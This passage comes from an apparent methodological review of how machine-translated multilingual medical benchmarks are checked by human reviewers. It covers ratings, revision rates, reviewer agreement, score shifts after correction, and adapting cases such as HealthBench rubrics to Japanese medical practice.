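These ratings are high, but a high average can include a minority of bad translations. An average accuracy of 4.72 could mean that 72% of the translations were rated 5 and the rest 4, or that 93% were rated 5 and 7% were mistranslated badly enough to be rated 1. The team has published the individual ratings and comments, so other researchers can check which is closer to the truth.

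The team's list of contributors gives the experts' affiliations but not the languages they reviewed. The affiliations are in Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Puerto Rico, South Korea, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States, with none in Africa or in a German-speaking country. It is therefore unclear whether the Swahili, Zulu and German reviewers practise medicine in those languages, which would help them judge what sounds natural to doctors who do. The affiliations are not evidence that these reviewers lacked fluency, since many doctors work far from where they learned a language.

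### Counting revised words

The revision figures in the table use word-level edit distance, the smallest number of single-word changes that turns one text into another. Each change inserts a word, deletes a word or substitutes one word for another. Dividing the total by the length of the text gives the share of words revised:

revision rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / number of words

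Suppose a corrected vignette has 60 words, and the reviewer's only change was to turn "has eased with rest" into "has not eased with rest". The revision rate for that one insertion is 1/60, or 1.7%, but the change reverses a finding. Chest pain that comes on with exertion and goes away with rest suggests stable angina, which is caused by narrowed heart arteries and can usually wait for a planned appointment. Pain that continues for 40 minutes at rest suggests a heart attack.

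Suppose the reviewer instead changed "She denies shortness of breath" to "She says that she is not short of breath". This takes two substitutions and four insertions, or about 10% of the vignette. A doctor would learn the same thing from either sentence, but the revision counts six times as much as the missing "not".

The rate also depends on what counts as a word. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program has to divide the text, and programs differ in where they divide it. Swahili and Zulu build the negative into the verb. In Swahili, *yamepungua* describes pain that has eased and *hayajapungua* describes pain that has not, so restoring a missing negative replaces a word instead of adding one. Excluding German, the three languages written without spaces have the highest revision rates in the table, at 5% to 9%, while the others range from 1% to 3%. How programs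 divide the text may account for some of this difference.

### Why ratings and edits disagree

Across the eight languages, accuracy ratings show little relation to revision rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. If reviewers edited bad translations more than good ones, the correlation would be negative, and it would reach −1 if the worse-rated languages always had more revision. German has the second-highest accuracy rating and by far the most revision, while Swahili has the lowest ratings and little revision.

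Corrections to formatting and character encoding partly explain German's 12.1% rate. A stray symbol repeated throughout a text can raise the rate without affecting any reader's understanding. *HealMed* also points out that reviewers differ in how bad a phrase must be before they change it. One reviewer may give a sentence a 5 and still polish it, while another gives it a 4 and leaves it unchanged.

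Studies of professional translation confirm that many edits are matters of taste. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human revisers changed 52% of the segments in other people's translations. About a quarter of their edits did not affect how literal the text was, and these included changes of style and grammar as well as factual corrections. Language models given the same task rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments, so their edits would be an even poorer guide to the number of errors.

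In *DivEMT* (2022), professionals edited machine translations into several languages, and the amount of editing varied widely with the translation system and the language. Translations into languages with more complex word forms, or less closely related to English, needed more changes on average. The amount of editing matched automatic quality scores poorly, as do the revision rates and ratings in the table.

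### Comparing languages rated by different people

A separate group of experts reviewed each language, so the table can't be used to rank the translations by quality. Spanish scored 0.42 points higher than Swahili for accuracy, which could mean that the Spanish translations were better, the Spanish reviewers were more lenient, or both. Licht and colleagues report that evaluators' standards vary greatly with the quality they expect and how much machine translation they have seen. For example, a Zulu speaker used to poor translations might give a 5 to a translation when a Spanish speaker would give a 4 to one of equal quality.

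Their remedy is a calibration set, a fixed collection of English sentence pairs that all evaluators rate in addition to the material in their own language. Each pair consists of a machine translation into English and a human one, with a score that earlier evaluators agreed on. The adjustment for a language is the agreed average minus its evaluators' average. If the agreed average is 3.0 and the evaluators gave 3.2, they were too lenient, and the researchers subtract 0.2 from all the scores for that language. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a project to build translation systems for many languages, used the same method.

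If the Spanish reviewers were 0.2 points too lenient and the Swahili reviewers 0.2 points too strict, calibration would remove nearly all of the 0.42-point difference. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes people apply the same standard when comparing two English sentences as when comparing English with Swahili. Calibration also works less well near the top of the scale, where lenient and strict reviewers may all give a 5.

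### Agreement between reviewers

Even reviewers of the same language may disagree. For GlobMed, Yang and colleagues had two medical experts independently rate 300 randomly chosen translations in each of six languages on three criteria very similar to HealMed's. They counted the experts as agreeing when both ratings fell in the same band (1–2, 3 or 4–5). The last column averages agreement across the three criteria.

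| Language | Accuracy | Fluency | Completeness | Agreement on accuracy, % | Overall agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.93 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| German | 4.84 | 4.69 | 4.79 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Japanese | 4.77 | 4.63 | 4.95 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Korean | 4.69 | 4.50 | 4.77 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Swahili | 4.41 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Yoruba | 3.74 | 3.86 | 4.85 | 53.0 | 70.0 |

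Chance alone could produce much of the near-perfect agreement in most languages. If two experts each put 98% of the translations in the top band, they will agree about 96% of the time even if they choose the other 2% at random. The kappa statistic corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 96% would give a kappa of about zero.

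For nearly half of the Yoruba translations, the experts' accuracy ratings fell in different bands, so the average of 3.74 combines two quite different opinions. They agreed on completeness 97% of the time, which suggests that they saw the same content in the text but disagreed about whether the words were right. One possible reason is that Yoruba lacks settled equivalents for many medical terms.

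The German, Japanese and Swahili ratings are within about 0.1 points of those for *HealMed*, whose translations into these languages came from GlobMed. This suggests the ratings are fairly reproducible when the criteria and translation source stay the same. However, the two research teams share several members and may have shared reviewers too.

Professional translators also agree only moderately. When Licht and colleagues had three evaluators judge the same translations of social media posts, the average kappa was 0.55 on a scale of how closely each translation matched the original's meaning. It was lower, at 0.42, when the evaluators made the fewest edits needed to match the source and counted the critical errors.

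### Separate ratings for medicine and language

Few people are both clinicians and good judges of prose in Hausa or Amharic. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two groups. Its benchmark has 15,774 open-ended questions in 13 languages. GPT-4o wrote the questions separately in each language from MedlinePlus, a US government health information site, so the reviewers had no source text to compare them with.

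Medical professionals rated each question and its answer from 1 to 5 for medical correctness. Native speakers rated whether the text was grammatical, natural and entirely in the target language, and whether its medical terms were acceptable. Their instructions allowed common loanwords. The team reports that reviewers revised culture-specific terms and removed inappropriate content. The reviewers included physicians, advanced medical students and doctoral candidates in nursing.

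Dividing the review between native speakers and clinicians lets a team recruit a teacher and a doctor instead of searching for one person with both skills. It is riskier for translated items if neither group sees the English. If the translation changes a dose, the vignette can still read fluently to the native speaker, and the doctor will object only if the change makes the answer wrong or the case implausible. A bilingual reader would still have to compare the translation with the source.

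The average rating for medical correctness was 4.89, and the lowest was 4.45, in Amharic. In nine of the 13 languages, the medical and language ratings were identical to two decimal places. Four of these pairs were perfect scores of 5.00, but the others included 4.45 in Amharic, 4.60 in Turkish and 4.70 in Thai. Two groups judging different qualities would rarely produce such matches, so the ratings may not have been fully independent.

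Yoruba received 5.00 for both qualities, compared with 3.74 for accuracy in GlobMed. The two projects used different texts, raters and instructions, so the difference does not show that GPT-4o writes better Yoruba than the GlobMed pipeline.

### Anchoring on the machine draft

People who correct a draft tend to keep its wording even where they would have written something else themselves, a tendency called anchoring. *StalePO* (2026) measured it in 24,220 English segments that an older system had translated into Hindi and people had then corrected. The researchers also had a newer language model translate the same segments. The corrected text was closer to the older system's draft in 55% of the segments and closer to the newer model's version in 24%. The newer model's own wording preferences might account for some of this difference, but the simplest explanation is that the editors repaired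 the draft instead of translating from scratch.

A corrected translation can therefore be free of errors and still read like translated English. A Japanese doctor, for example, might find no mistakes in a corrected vignette but never write a patient's history that way. *Post-editese* (2019) describes corrected machine translation as an exaggerated form of "translationese", the features that distinguish translations from texts originally written in the language, such as simpler and more uniform wording and phrasing carried over from the source.

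Anchoring can also affect the second reviewer, who works from the first reviewer's text. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) tested the usual practice in the translation industry, in which one person corrects the machine's output and another reviews the result. The researchers mixed some uncorrected machine output into the second stage, and reviewers changed it less than they changed some of the corrected texts. The uncorrected output may have been good, but reviewers may also look less hard for errors in a text they expect to be finished.

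Research teams can check for anchoring by having a translator translate a small sample of items from the English alone, then comparing the result with the corrected version. They can also ask a clinician to answer each item from the translation before seeing the source. This would reveal errors that change the answer, such as the missing "not" that turns a heart attack into stable angina.

### English terms in other languages

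Some edits turn a translated term back into English. This can be correct local usage, though an outsider might take it for a failure to translate. The *HealMed* team asked Japanese and Thai clinicians how they prefer to see medical terms.

The Japanese clinician generally wanted abbreviations in Japanese but made an exception for many investigations. Doctors in Japan commonly use English abbreviations for blood counts, liver function tests, and scans such as CT and MRI because they are shorter and familiar. If a concept occurs only once, however, spelling it out may be clearer than abbreviating it in either language.

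The Thai clinician described much wider use of English. Many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so the English form is more standard and less ambiguous. A long chemical name can be harder to understand in Thai letters, because the doctor may have to reconstruct the English word to recognise it. Reviewers changed 9.1% of words in Thai, and some of these changes may therefore have restored English terms.

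Vietnamese doctors also use English terms. *ViMedCSS* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese medical speech, describes English names for drugs, procedures and laboratory markers as pervasive in otherwise Vietnamese sentences. *MultiMed-ST* (2025), which covers medical speech translation, notes that translators into other languages commonly keep English medical terms too. Requiring every term to be translated would make such texts less natural to the doctors who read them.

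The right term also depends on the reader. Some HealMed questions come from the public, and a Thai patient may not know an English term that every Thai doctor uses. The team recommends judging whether a term has the right meaning separately from whether it follows local usage. Its evidence on usage comes from only a few clinicians, so usage may differ in other hospitals or specialties.

### Time and cost

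Careful review takes experts a lot of time. The 8,000 translations in *HealMed* each needed two readings, which came to about 700 readings per expert. If each reading took five minutes, the review would have taken more than 1,300 hours in total. The team had difficulty recruiting clinicians because of their workloads, and experts evaluated models' answers in only some of the languages.

Onyame and colleagues relied on unpaid volunteers, who received 50 to 100 questions at a time and took one to two hours per batch. That is roughly a minute per question, enough to read a short question and answer but not to compare a long vignette with its source word by word. For GlobMed, experts rated 1,800 translations across six languages. Reading all 800,000 of its entries once at the volunteers' pace would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

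Teams with a limited budget have to choose between reviewing a sample of a large benchmark and reviewing all of a small one. A random sample is enough to estimate the average quality of the translations, but errors in the unread items remain uncorrected. Someone therefore needs to read every item if researchers will use the benchmark to compare languages question by question.

### What a benchmark should report about its review

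Published benchmarks vary widely in how much they disclose about human review. In *HealMed*'s comparison of seven multilingual medical benchmarks, human reviewers had read every item in four, 14% of the items in MMedBench and 10% in XMedBench. BRIDGE did not report its share, and three of the seven did not give the number of reviewers. Only HealMed reported ratings or revision rates for its translations, and only HealMed compared models' scores before and after correction.

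Benchmark developers should state, for each language, how many people reviewed the items, what medical and translation experience the reviewers had, and whether they saw the English source. The developers should also publish the average rating, the full distribution of ratings, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Releasing both the machine-translated and the corrected versions lets other researchers study the effect of the corrections.

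The most useful addition would be a count of the corrections that changed a clinical finding or the correct answer. To use invented numbers, a report might state that two Swahili-speaking physicians compared all 1,000 items with the English and edited 140 of them, and that 12 of the edits changed a clinical finding and four changed the correct answer. A reader would learn much more about the benchmark from these counts than from a revision rate of 1.8%.

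## How correcting the translation changes the scores

To test whether corrections change a benchmark's results, researchers give the same models the machine-translated and corrected versions of the same items, then compare each model's two scores. Ratings and revision rates cannot show this effect because they describe only the benchmark's text. *HealMed* is the main medical example of such a paired comparison.

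### Translation artifacts before medical benchmarks

Concern about translated tests began outside medicine. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) studied inference items whose premise and hypothesis were translated separately. Suppose the English premise is "The man had a heart attack in 2019" and the hypothesis is "The man has had a heart attack." A Spanish translation might use *infarto* in the premise and *ataque al corazón* in the hypothesis. The logic is unchanged, but the statements now share fewer words, and models of that period tended to answer "entailment" when the overlap was high.

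To isolate the effect of translation, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish, which professionals and software then translated into English. They also trained models on English text translated into Spanish or Finnish and back. This training raised average accuracy across 15 languages on a translated test by up to 4.6 points, but brought no clear gain on items in their original language. The models had adapted to translated text without getting better at inference.

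*Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when software translates a question without its options, grammatical gender can also single out one option. Suppose a Spanish question ends "the most likely diagnosis is *un*", and the options are *infarto*, *neumonía*, *embolia* and *pericarditis*. Only *infarto* fits the article, because the other three are feminine. This makes the question easier if *infarto* is correct and misleading if it is not.

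*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined cultural and linguistic bias in multilingual versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Recovered in Translation* later documented four kinds of error in MMLU translations from that project and an earlier one.

### Subtracting the change in English

A score can change between two runs for reasons unrelated to translation, such as an update to the model. The HealMed team therefore used English as a control, because the English text is the same in both versions. For each model and dataset, the adjusted shift is the change in the target language minus the change in English:

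adjusted shift = (*C*ₗ − *M*ₗ) − (*C*ₑ − *M*ₑ)

Here *C* is the score in the run with the corrected version, *M* is the score in the run with the machine-translated version, and the subscripts stand for the target language and English. Suppose a model answers 45 of 75 Swahili questions correctly before correction and 49 after, a rise from 60.0% to 65.3%. In English it answers 60 correctly in the first run and 61 in the second, a rise from 80.0% to 81.3%. The adjusted shift is 5.3 − 1.3 = 4.0 points.

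The team tested 14 models on the multiple-choice and inference items. For each language, it averaged the absolute values of the adjusted shifts across models and datasets. The averages were 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, all higher than in any of the five higher-resource target languages. The average change in English was +0.2 points.

Reviewers changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, the language whose scores shifted most, so the results may not mean that correction matters most where translation is hardest.

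Correcting a few words can still have a large effect, for example when the translation has left out a "not". On a set of 75 questions, a shift of 5.8 points is about four questions. If the reviewers had rewritten a tenth of the words in each Zulu item they edited, they would have edited about eight of the 75 items. To produce the shift, the edits to half of those items would have to change whether a typical model answered correctly, all in the same direction. Most edits probably have a much smaller effect, so chance needs a closer look as an explanation.

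### How much of the shift could be chance

Random noise raises the average absolute change, because gains and losses can't cancel. If four models' scores change by −4, +5, −3 and +3 points, the ordinary average is +0.25, but the average absolute change is 3.75. The +0.2 points for English is an ordinary average, so it could be small even if individual English scores moved a lot. The right comparison for Zulu's 5.8 is the average absolute change in English, which the HealMed paper does not report.

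The scores contain some noise because each model answered each item only once, with no fixed random seed. Where the model allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.7. A model can therefore answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

The size of this effect depends on the number of questions. Each of the four multiple-choice datasets has 75 questions per language, and each of the two inference datasets has 150. Suppose nothing changes between two runs except the model's random choices, and let *f* be the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. If switches in both directions are equally likely, the adjusted shift on *n* questions has a standard deviation of

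√((*f*ₗ + *f*ₑ) / *n*)

If the corrections have no effect, but 10% of answers in the target language and 5% in English switch between right and wrong at random, the target-language change minus the English change has a standard deviation of 4.5 points on 75 questions. Its average absolute size is about 0.8 times that, or 3.6 points. Subtracting the English change adds noise because the English score also varies at random.

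The last column comes from running the same calculation backwards. It shows how large the combined share of switching answers in the target language and English would have to be for chance alone to produce the published average.

| Language | Average absolute shift, points | Combined share of switching answers needed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3.8 | 21 |
| Thai | 4.9 | 35 |
| Zulu | 5.8 | 49 |

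Without repeated runs, the shares of answers that switch by chance are unknown. A combined 21% for Swahili seems possible, for example with 15% switching in Swahili and 6% in English. A combined 49% for Zulu is less plausible, because the strongest models answer most Zulu questions correctly and are unlikely to switch answers that often. Chance could therefore account for much of the Swahili figure, but probably not all of the Zulu one.

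Weak models may also contribute to the Zulu figure by failing to give valid answers. On one corrected Zulu dataset, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode answered one question in 75 correctly, far fewer than guessing would give, probably because it failed to return a usable option letter most of the time. A slightly different wording, or just another run, could change how often such a model gives a valid letter, which would change its score even if its ability to interpret the case stayed the same.

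The Thai result is more convincing. Models did about as well on the corrected items in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese, so random switching should be about equally common in all three languages, but the average shift was larger in Thai. The Thai translations were also revised more and came from a different system.

Ordinary averages of the score changes across the 14 models are better evidence than averages of their absolute values, because random gains and losses mostly cancel. The largest average Thai shift on a single dataset was 6.9 points, on the 75 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If rerunning the models switched 20% of answers in Thai and English combined, the standard deviation of this average would be only 1.4 points, so rerun noise is a poor explanation for the shift.

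Correcting the translations raised MedNLI scores by 3.4 points in Chinese and 3.3 in Swahili, and BioNLI scores by 3.2 points in Zulu. MedNLI tests inference with statements based on clinical notes, while BioNLI uses scientific abstracts. The Zulu rise is the least certain of the three because weak models guessing between BioNLI's two options would often switch answers.

Even if the effect is real for these questions, it may not hold for others. The 6.9-point shift in Thai amounts to about five questions per model, so a few badly translated questions could have caused most of it. Another sample of 75 might contain more of them, or none.

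These shifts matter more in languages where the accuracy gap with English is small. On the corrected version, average accuracy was 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English, so even a consistent 5.8-point shift would be only a fifth of the gap. In Thai, the gap was 5.9 points, not much larger than the average shift of 4.9.

### Controls that would settle the question

The simplest control is to run the machine-translated version twice and calculate the average absolute shift between runs in the same way. If two runs of identical Zulu text differ by nearly 5.8 points, the published figure is mostly noise. If they differ by two points, correction probably had a substantial effect. Averaging scores over several runs of each version would also reduce the noise.

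Another control uses the items that reviewers did not edit, whose text is identical in both versions. Any change in scores on those items is unrelated to correction. A real effect should appear mainly in the edited items, especially those where an edit changed a clinical finding. Researchers who have each model's answers to individual questions could check this with statistical tests for paired data, without rerunning the models.

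### Free-text answers

For free-text questions, the team compared the two versions using five open-weight models. GPT-5.5 graded their answers from 1 to 5. The average absolute change in score ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 points across the eight languages and was largest in Chinese.

Correcting the translation lowered scores in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and dataset. The largest fall was 0.15 points, in Chinese on LiveQA, which contains questions from the public. On ExpertQA-Bio, a set of biology questions, scores fell by 0.11 points in Spanish and Japanese. LiveQA scores rose slightly in Japanese, Portuguese and Zulu.

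The 24 results are not independent, because the eight languages in each dataset share one English control. If the English answers happened to score 0.05 points higher in the second run, all eight adjusted shifts would drop by 0.05, and shifts this small could easily change sign. We therefore can't use the 1% or so chance of at least 18 falls that we would calculate if the results were independent and rises and falls were equally likely.

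ExpertQA-Bio has 40 questions per language and LiveQA has 200. If two scores for the same question typically differ by 0.7 points between runs, the adjusted average for five models would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 points on ExpertQA-Bio and 0.03 on LiveQA. In that case, a fall of 0.11 on ExpertQA-Bio could be chance, but the fall of 0.15 on LiveQA probably is not.

### Repaired errors

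Correction should raise a score when it repairs an error that had changed the question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* estimates how translation errors affect scores on general benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. It controlled for whether each of eight models solved the English original and for faults in the English text. The chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation had at least one marked error.

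In one set of annotations, 63% of the translated observations had an error, and an error was associated with a 6.76-point drop in score. The overall loss was therefore about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points. The models' ranking barely changed, because their scores all fell by similar amounts. However, the link between errors and lower scores is a correlation, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to understand, even in a perfect translation.

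In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected the translations in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages, and reran the models. One German translation had dropped a "not", so it asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not. The team also found that the scoring program misread some numbers, such as the French "2.000" (two thousand), which it read as two.

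The two corrections had separate effects, as these scores for GPT-5 show (% correct):

| Translation | Scoring program | English | German | French | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6 | 93.6 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Original | Improved | 97.6 | 93.6 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6 | 99.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Corrected | Improved | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 |

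The gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, equivalent to three questions. Corrections to scoring and translation both contributed to the improvement in French, while translation accounted for all of it in Japanese. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 12B still had noticeable gaps, so problems with the test cannot fully explain their lower scores.

These results probably overstate what an ordinary review would achieve. Peter and colleagues retranslated a problem when most of the strong models failed it, and revised it again if the models still failed. This method finds errors that make a problem harder but misses those that make it easier or have no effect. One translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still solved the problem, and the team found the mistake only by reading the translation. They also reworded 22 English problems, so English was not an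 unchanged control. The HealMed reviewers read every translation regardless of how models had performed on it, so their corrections could raise or lower scores.

### Literal wording

Correcting a translation can also lower a model's score if the machine's wording was easier for the model to process. A literal translation keeps English sentence structure and often English terms, which may help a model trained mostly on English medical text. A reviewer who replaces this wording with what a Japanese doctor would write makes the case more realistic but possibly harder for the model. In Thai, corrections could instead raise scores, because reviewers may have restored English terms.

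Evidence for this explanation is thin. When Artetxe and colleagues tested two models on English translations of their Spanish items, the models scored slightly higher on the machine translation than on the professional one, by 0.3 points for one model and 1.0 for the other. Both models are now very old. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* also cites a 2024 study by Choenni and colleagues, which found that machine-translated tests may overestimate models' ability, especially in lower-resource languages.

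### A grader that favours literal wording

The automated grader may also bias free-text scores. The HealMed team suggests that it may be more closely aligned with the literal phrasing of machine-translated questions and reference answers. If a model and the reference answer both use a word-for-word translation of an English term, the grader may score the answer as a close match. Once a reviewer replaces the term in the reference with the one that local doctors use, the grader may score the same answer as less complete. This would explain why scores often fell on free-text questions, while the largest reported shifts on inference items were increases.

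Correction changed both the questions and the reference answers, so the comparison cannot separate this bias from the effect of literal wording on the models. Researchers could separate them by grading one fixed set of answers twice, first against the machine-translated reference and then against the corrected one. Any consistent difference would have to come from the reference or the grader. Hisada and colleagues used a regrading control in their work on JHealthBench-L.

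### Translated cases in MedErrBench

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the cases in *MedErrBench* separately in English, Chinese and Arabic. A model must decide whether a clinical note contains a medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, then find the faulty sentence and correct it. The benchmark has 1,024 notes in English, 1,000 in Chinese and 482 in Arabic, all reviewed by clinicians.

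Ma and colleagues also machine-translated the Chinese notes into English and Arabic. Most models did worse on the translations than on the Chinese originals in all three tasks, and the decline was largest in Arabic. They attribute the decline in Arabic mainly to the language's structure and a lack of training data. They also say that translated notes miss language-specific expressions and error patterns, and conclude that translated data cannot replace native data.

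The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly, because the drop in scores from Chinese to Arabic reflects both the quality of the translation and the models' ability in Arabic. Translation is also especially risky for this task because the software might correct the deliberate error without anyone noticing. If a note names the wrong drug and the translation substitutes the right one, a model that correctly finds no error in the translated note is marked wrong.

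To measure the effect of translation alone, the team would need Arabic-speaking clinicians to correct the notes translated from Chinese, then run the same models on the uncorrected and corrected translations. Comparing the translated notes with the native Arabic ones would not isolate this effect, because the two sets describe different cases. The native Arabic set has fewer hard items than the Chinese one, and 61% of its items test factual recall. Clinicians also found problems, such as outdated procedures, in about 12% of the native Arabic items.

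## Adapting cases to local medical practice

An accurately translated case can still have the wrong answer for the country where it is used. For example, an answer key that specifies 911 as the emergency number is wrong for Japan. The same problem can affect any item whose answer depends on a country's drugs, guidelines, insurance or vaccination schedule.

Diagnostic criteria can differ between countries, so even an accurately translated question may need a different answer. For example, a clinic blood pressure of 134/84 counts as stage 1 hypertension under American guidelines, but the threshold for hypertension in Japanese guidelines is 140/90.

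Hisada and colleagues give these examples of what they had to change for Japan:

| Element | Machine-translated version | Localized version |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Brazilian emergency numbers | 119 |
| Blood pressure | Stages used by the American Heart Association | Stages used by the Japanese Society of Hypertension |
| Crisis support | US helplines | A service of the Japanese health ministry |
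| Where to get screened | Providers in the insurer's network | Providers arranged by the town, employer or health insurer |
| Drug that temporarily replaces warfarin | Enoxaparin | Unfractionated heparin |

### Equivalence of meaning

Researchers who translate health questionnaires have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Guidelines for the Process of Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Self-Report Measures*, Beaton, Bombardier and colleagues (2000) distinguish four kinds of equivalence between an original and its translation. Semantic equivalence means that the words have the same meaning. Idiomatic equivalence means that expressions such as "feeling downhearted and blue" are replaced with a counterpart instead of translated literally. Experiential equivalence fails when a question asks about something people in the new country don't do, such as eating with a fork. Conceptual equivalence fails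 when a word covers different things in the two cultures, for example when "family" includes cousins and grandparents in only one of them.

A Japanese text that keeps "911" is semantically equivalent to the English but not experientially equivalent, because people in Japan dial 119 for an ambulance. Replacing it with "Call 119" preserves what the patient has to do.

Beaton and colleagues recommend cultural adaptation even when a questionnaire moves between countries that share a language. They also warn that a well-adapted item can become easier or harder than the original, so researchers have to test whether the new version measures the same thing. *Principles of Good Practice for the Translation and Cultural Adaptation Process* (Wild, Grove and colleagues, 2005) compares 12 existing sets of guidelines and combines them into ten steps. In one step, researchers ask a few patients what they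 understand each question to mean. In another, called harmonization, they compare all the language versions so that, for example, the German and Korean translators don't solve the same problem in incompatible ways.

The ten steps are meant to produce a version that is conceptually equivalent to the original and relevant to the new culture. These goals are harder to combine in a benchmark because its questions have right answers, unlike those in a questionnaire about a patient's own health. Changing a drug in a clinical case can make the answer key wrong, so the key has to be checked after the change.

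### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that Hisada and colleagues adapted, has 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its criteria, and a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most are specific to one conversation, but 34 general criteria recur across many.

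Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the automated grader judges the criteria one at a time. The score for a conversation is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a model answers a Japanese translation of the chest vignette. It writes that the woman may be having a heart attack, that she should call 119 and that she must not drive. It also uses the term "acute coronary syndrome" without explaining it. An invented rubric might look like this:

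| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call 911 | +9 | No |
| Explains that she may be having a heart attack | +6 | Yes |
| Tells her not to drive | +5 | Yes |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −4 | Yes |
| Advises her to wait until morning | −8 | No |

The positive points total 20, so the answer scores (6 + 5 − 4) / 20 = 0.35. If the first criterion used 119, the same answer would score 0.80.

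Negative points appear only in the numerator, so a harmful answer can score below zero. An answer that met only the last criterion would get −0.40. Hisada and colleagues average the scores of all conversations and then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) limits each conversation's score to that range before averaging. If two conversations score −0.40 and 0.80, the first method gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.40. Published HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same method.

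### Local answers marked wrong

The mismatch can arise without translation. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) put English questions from HealthBench to Myna Bolo, a chatbot that a Mumbai charity runs for women in an underserved community. They graded its 244 answers on sexual and reproductive health with HealthBench's rubrics, and the scores were consistently low.

When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in Indian markets, but the rubric listed fish sold in the United States. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it replied that government hospitals fit one free and that pharmacies sell the copper type for about 150 to 300 rupees, but the criterion required US insurance rules and a price in dollars.

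Other examples are less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine or a home remedy. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to the doctor, and lost points for not mentioning antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that the listed drugs need a prescription in India, if they are available there at all. An Indian psychiatrist might still have wanted the answer to mention that effective treatment exists. The study is qualitative, so it can't show how much of the low score came from local differences rather than weak answers.

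The questions also didn't say where the user lived. Myna Bolo could assume India because all its intended users live there, but a general-purpose model has to guess. Japanese text strongly suggests Japan, but Portuguese text could come from Brazil, where the ambulance number is 192, or Portugal, where it is 112. A localized case therefore needs to state or clearly imply the country before a rubric can fairly require that country's ambulance number.

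In an earlier Japanese study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much of HealthBench would need adapting. They machine-translated all 5,000 conversations and graded the Japanese answers against the original English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI had published for English. The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the material would work in Japan. It classified 17% of the conversations and 61% of the rubric criteria as needing changes or being unusable.

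The 61% probably refers to whole rubrics, because the counts behind it add up to exactly 5,000, which is the number of conversations in HealthBench. The benchmark has nearly ten times as many criteria. A rubric would count as needing adaptation even if only one of its 11 criteria mentioned an American hotline, so the share of individual criteria that need adaptation is likely to be much lower. No physician checked the classification.

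One of the study's examples is a criterion about using clobetasol on the scalp for up to ten nights without supervision. Clobetasol is a very strong steroid that requires a prescription in Japan. In another example, GPT-4.1 recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) to a patient with diabetes and failed a criterion that listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader also objected that the answer never advised eating more protein to feel full, so it might have failed even if the criterion had listed Japanese foods.

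### Building JHealthBench-L

JHealthBench-L, published in November 2026, replaces such guesses with physicians' decisions. It covers 79 consultations with patients or other lay users and has 1,022 criteria. Hisada and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the HealthBench conversations and criteria into Japanese. The team kept this machine-translated version as a baseline and sampled 300 consultations from it across 15 specialties.
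2. GPT-5.5 searched for Japanese sources, such as government pages, medical societies' guidelines and package inserts, and drafted a localized version that cited them.
3. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft for each case. For every message and criterion, the specialist could accept the translation, accept the draft, rewrite the text or delete it. Five specialists did this for 80 cases.
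4. Two other physicians reviewed each case independently, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the text.
5. The research team, led by its physician members, settled the remaining disagreements. It dropped one case, in which the user had asked for a translation from English into French.

The specialists started with 1,030 criteria. They adopted the model's proposal for 831 (80.7%), kept the plain translation for 14.5%, rewrote 4.4% from scratch and deleted five. The 80.7% overstates how much medical adaptation the model did, because 364 of the 831 adopted proposals were translations that didn't change the content. The specialists accepted 89.5% of the proposals that did change it.

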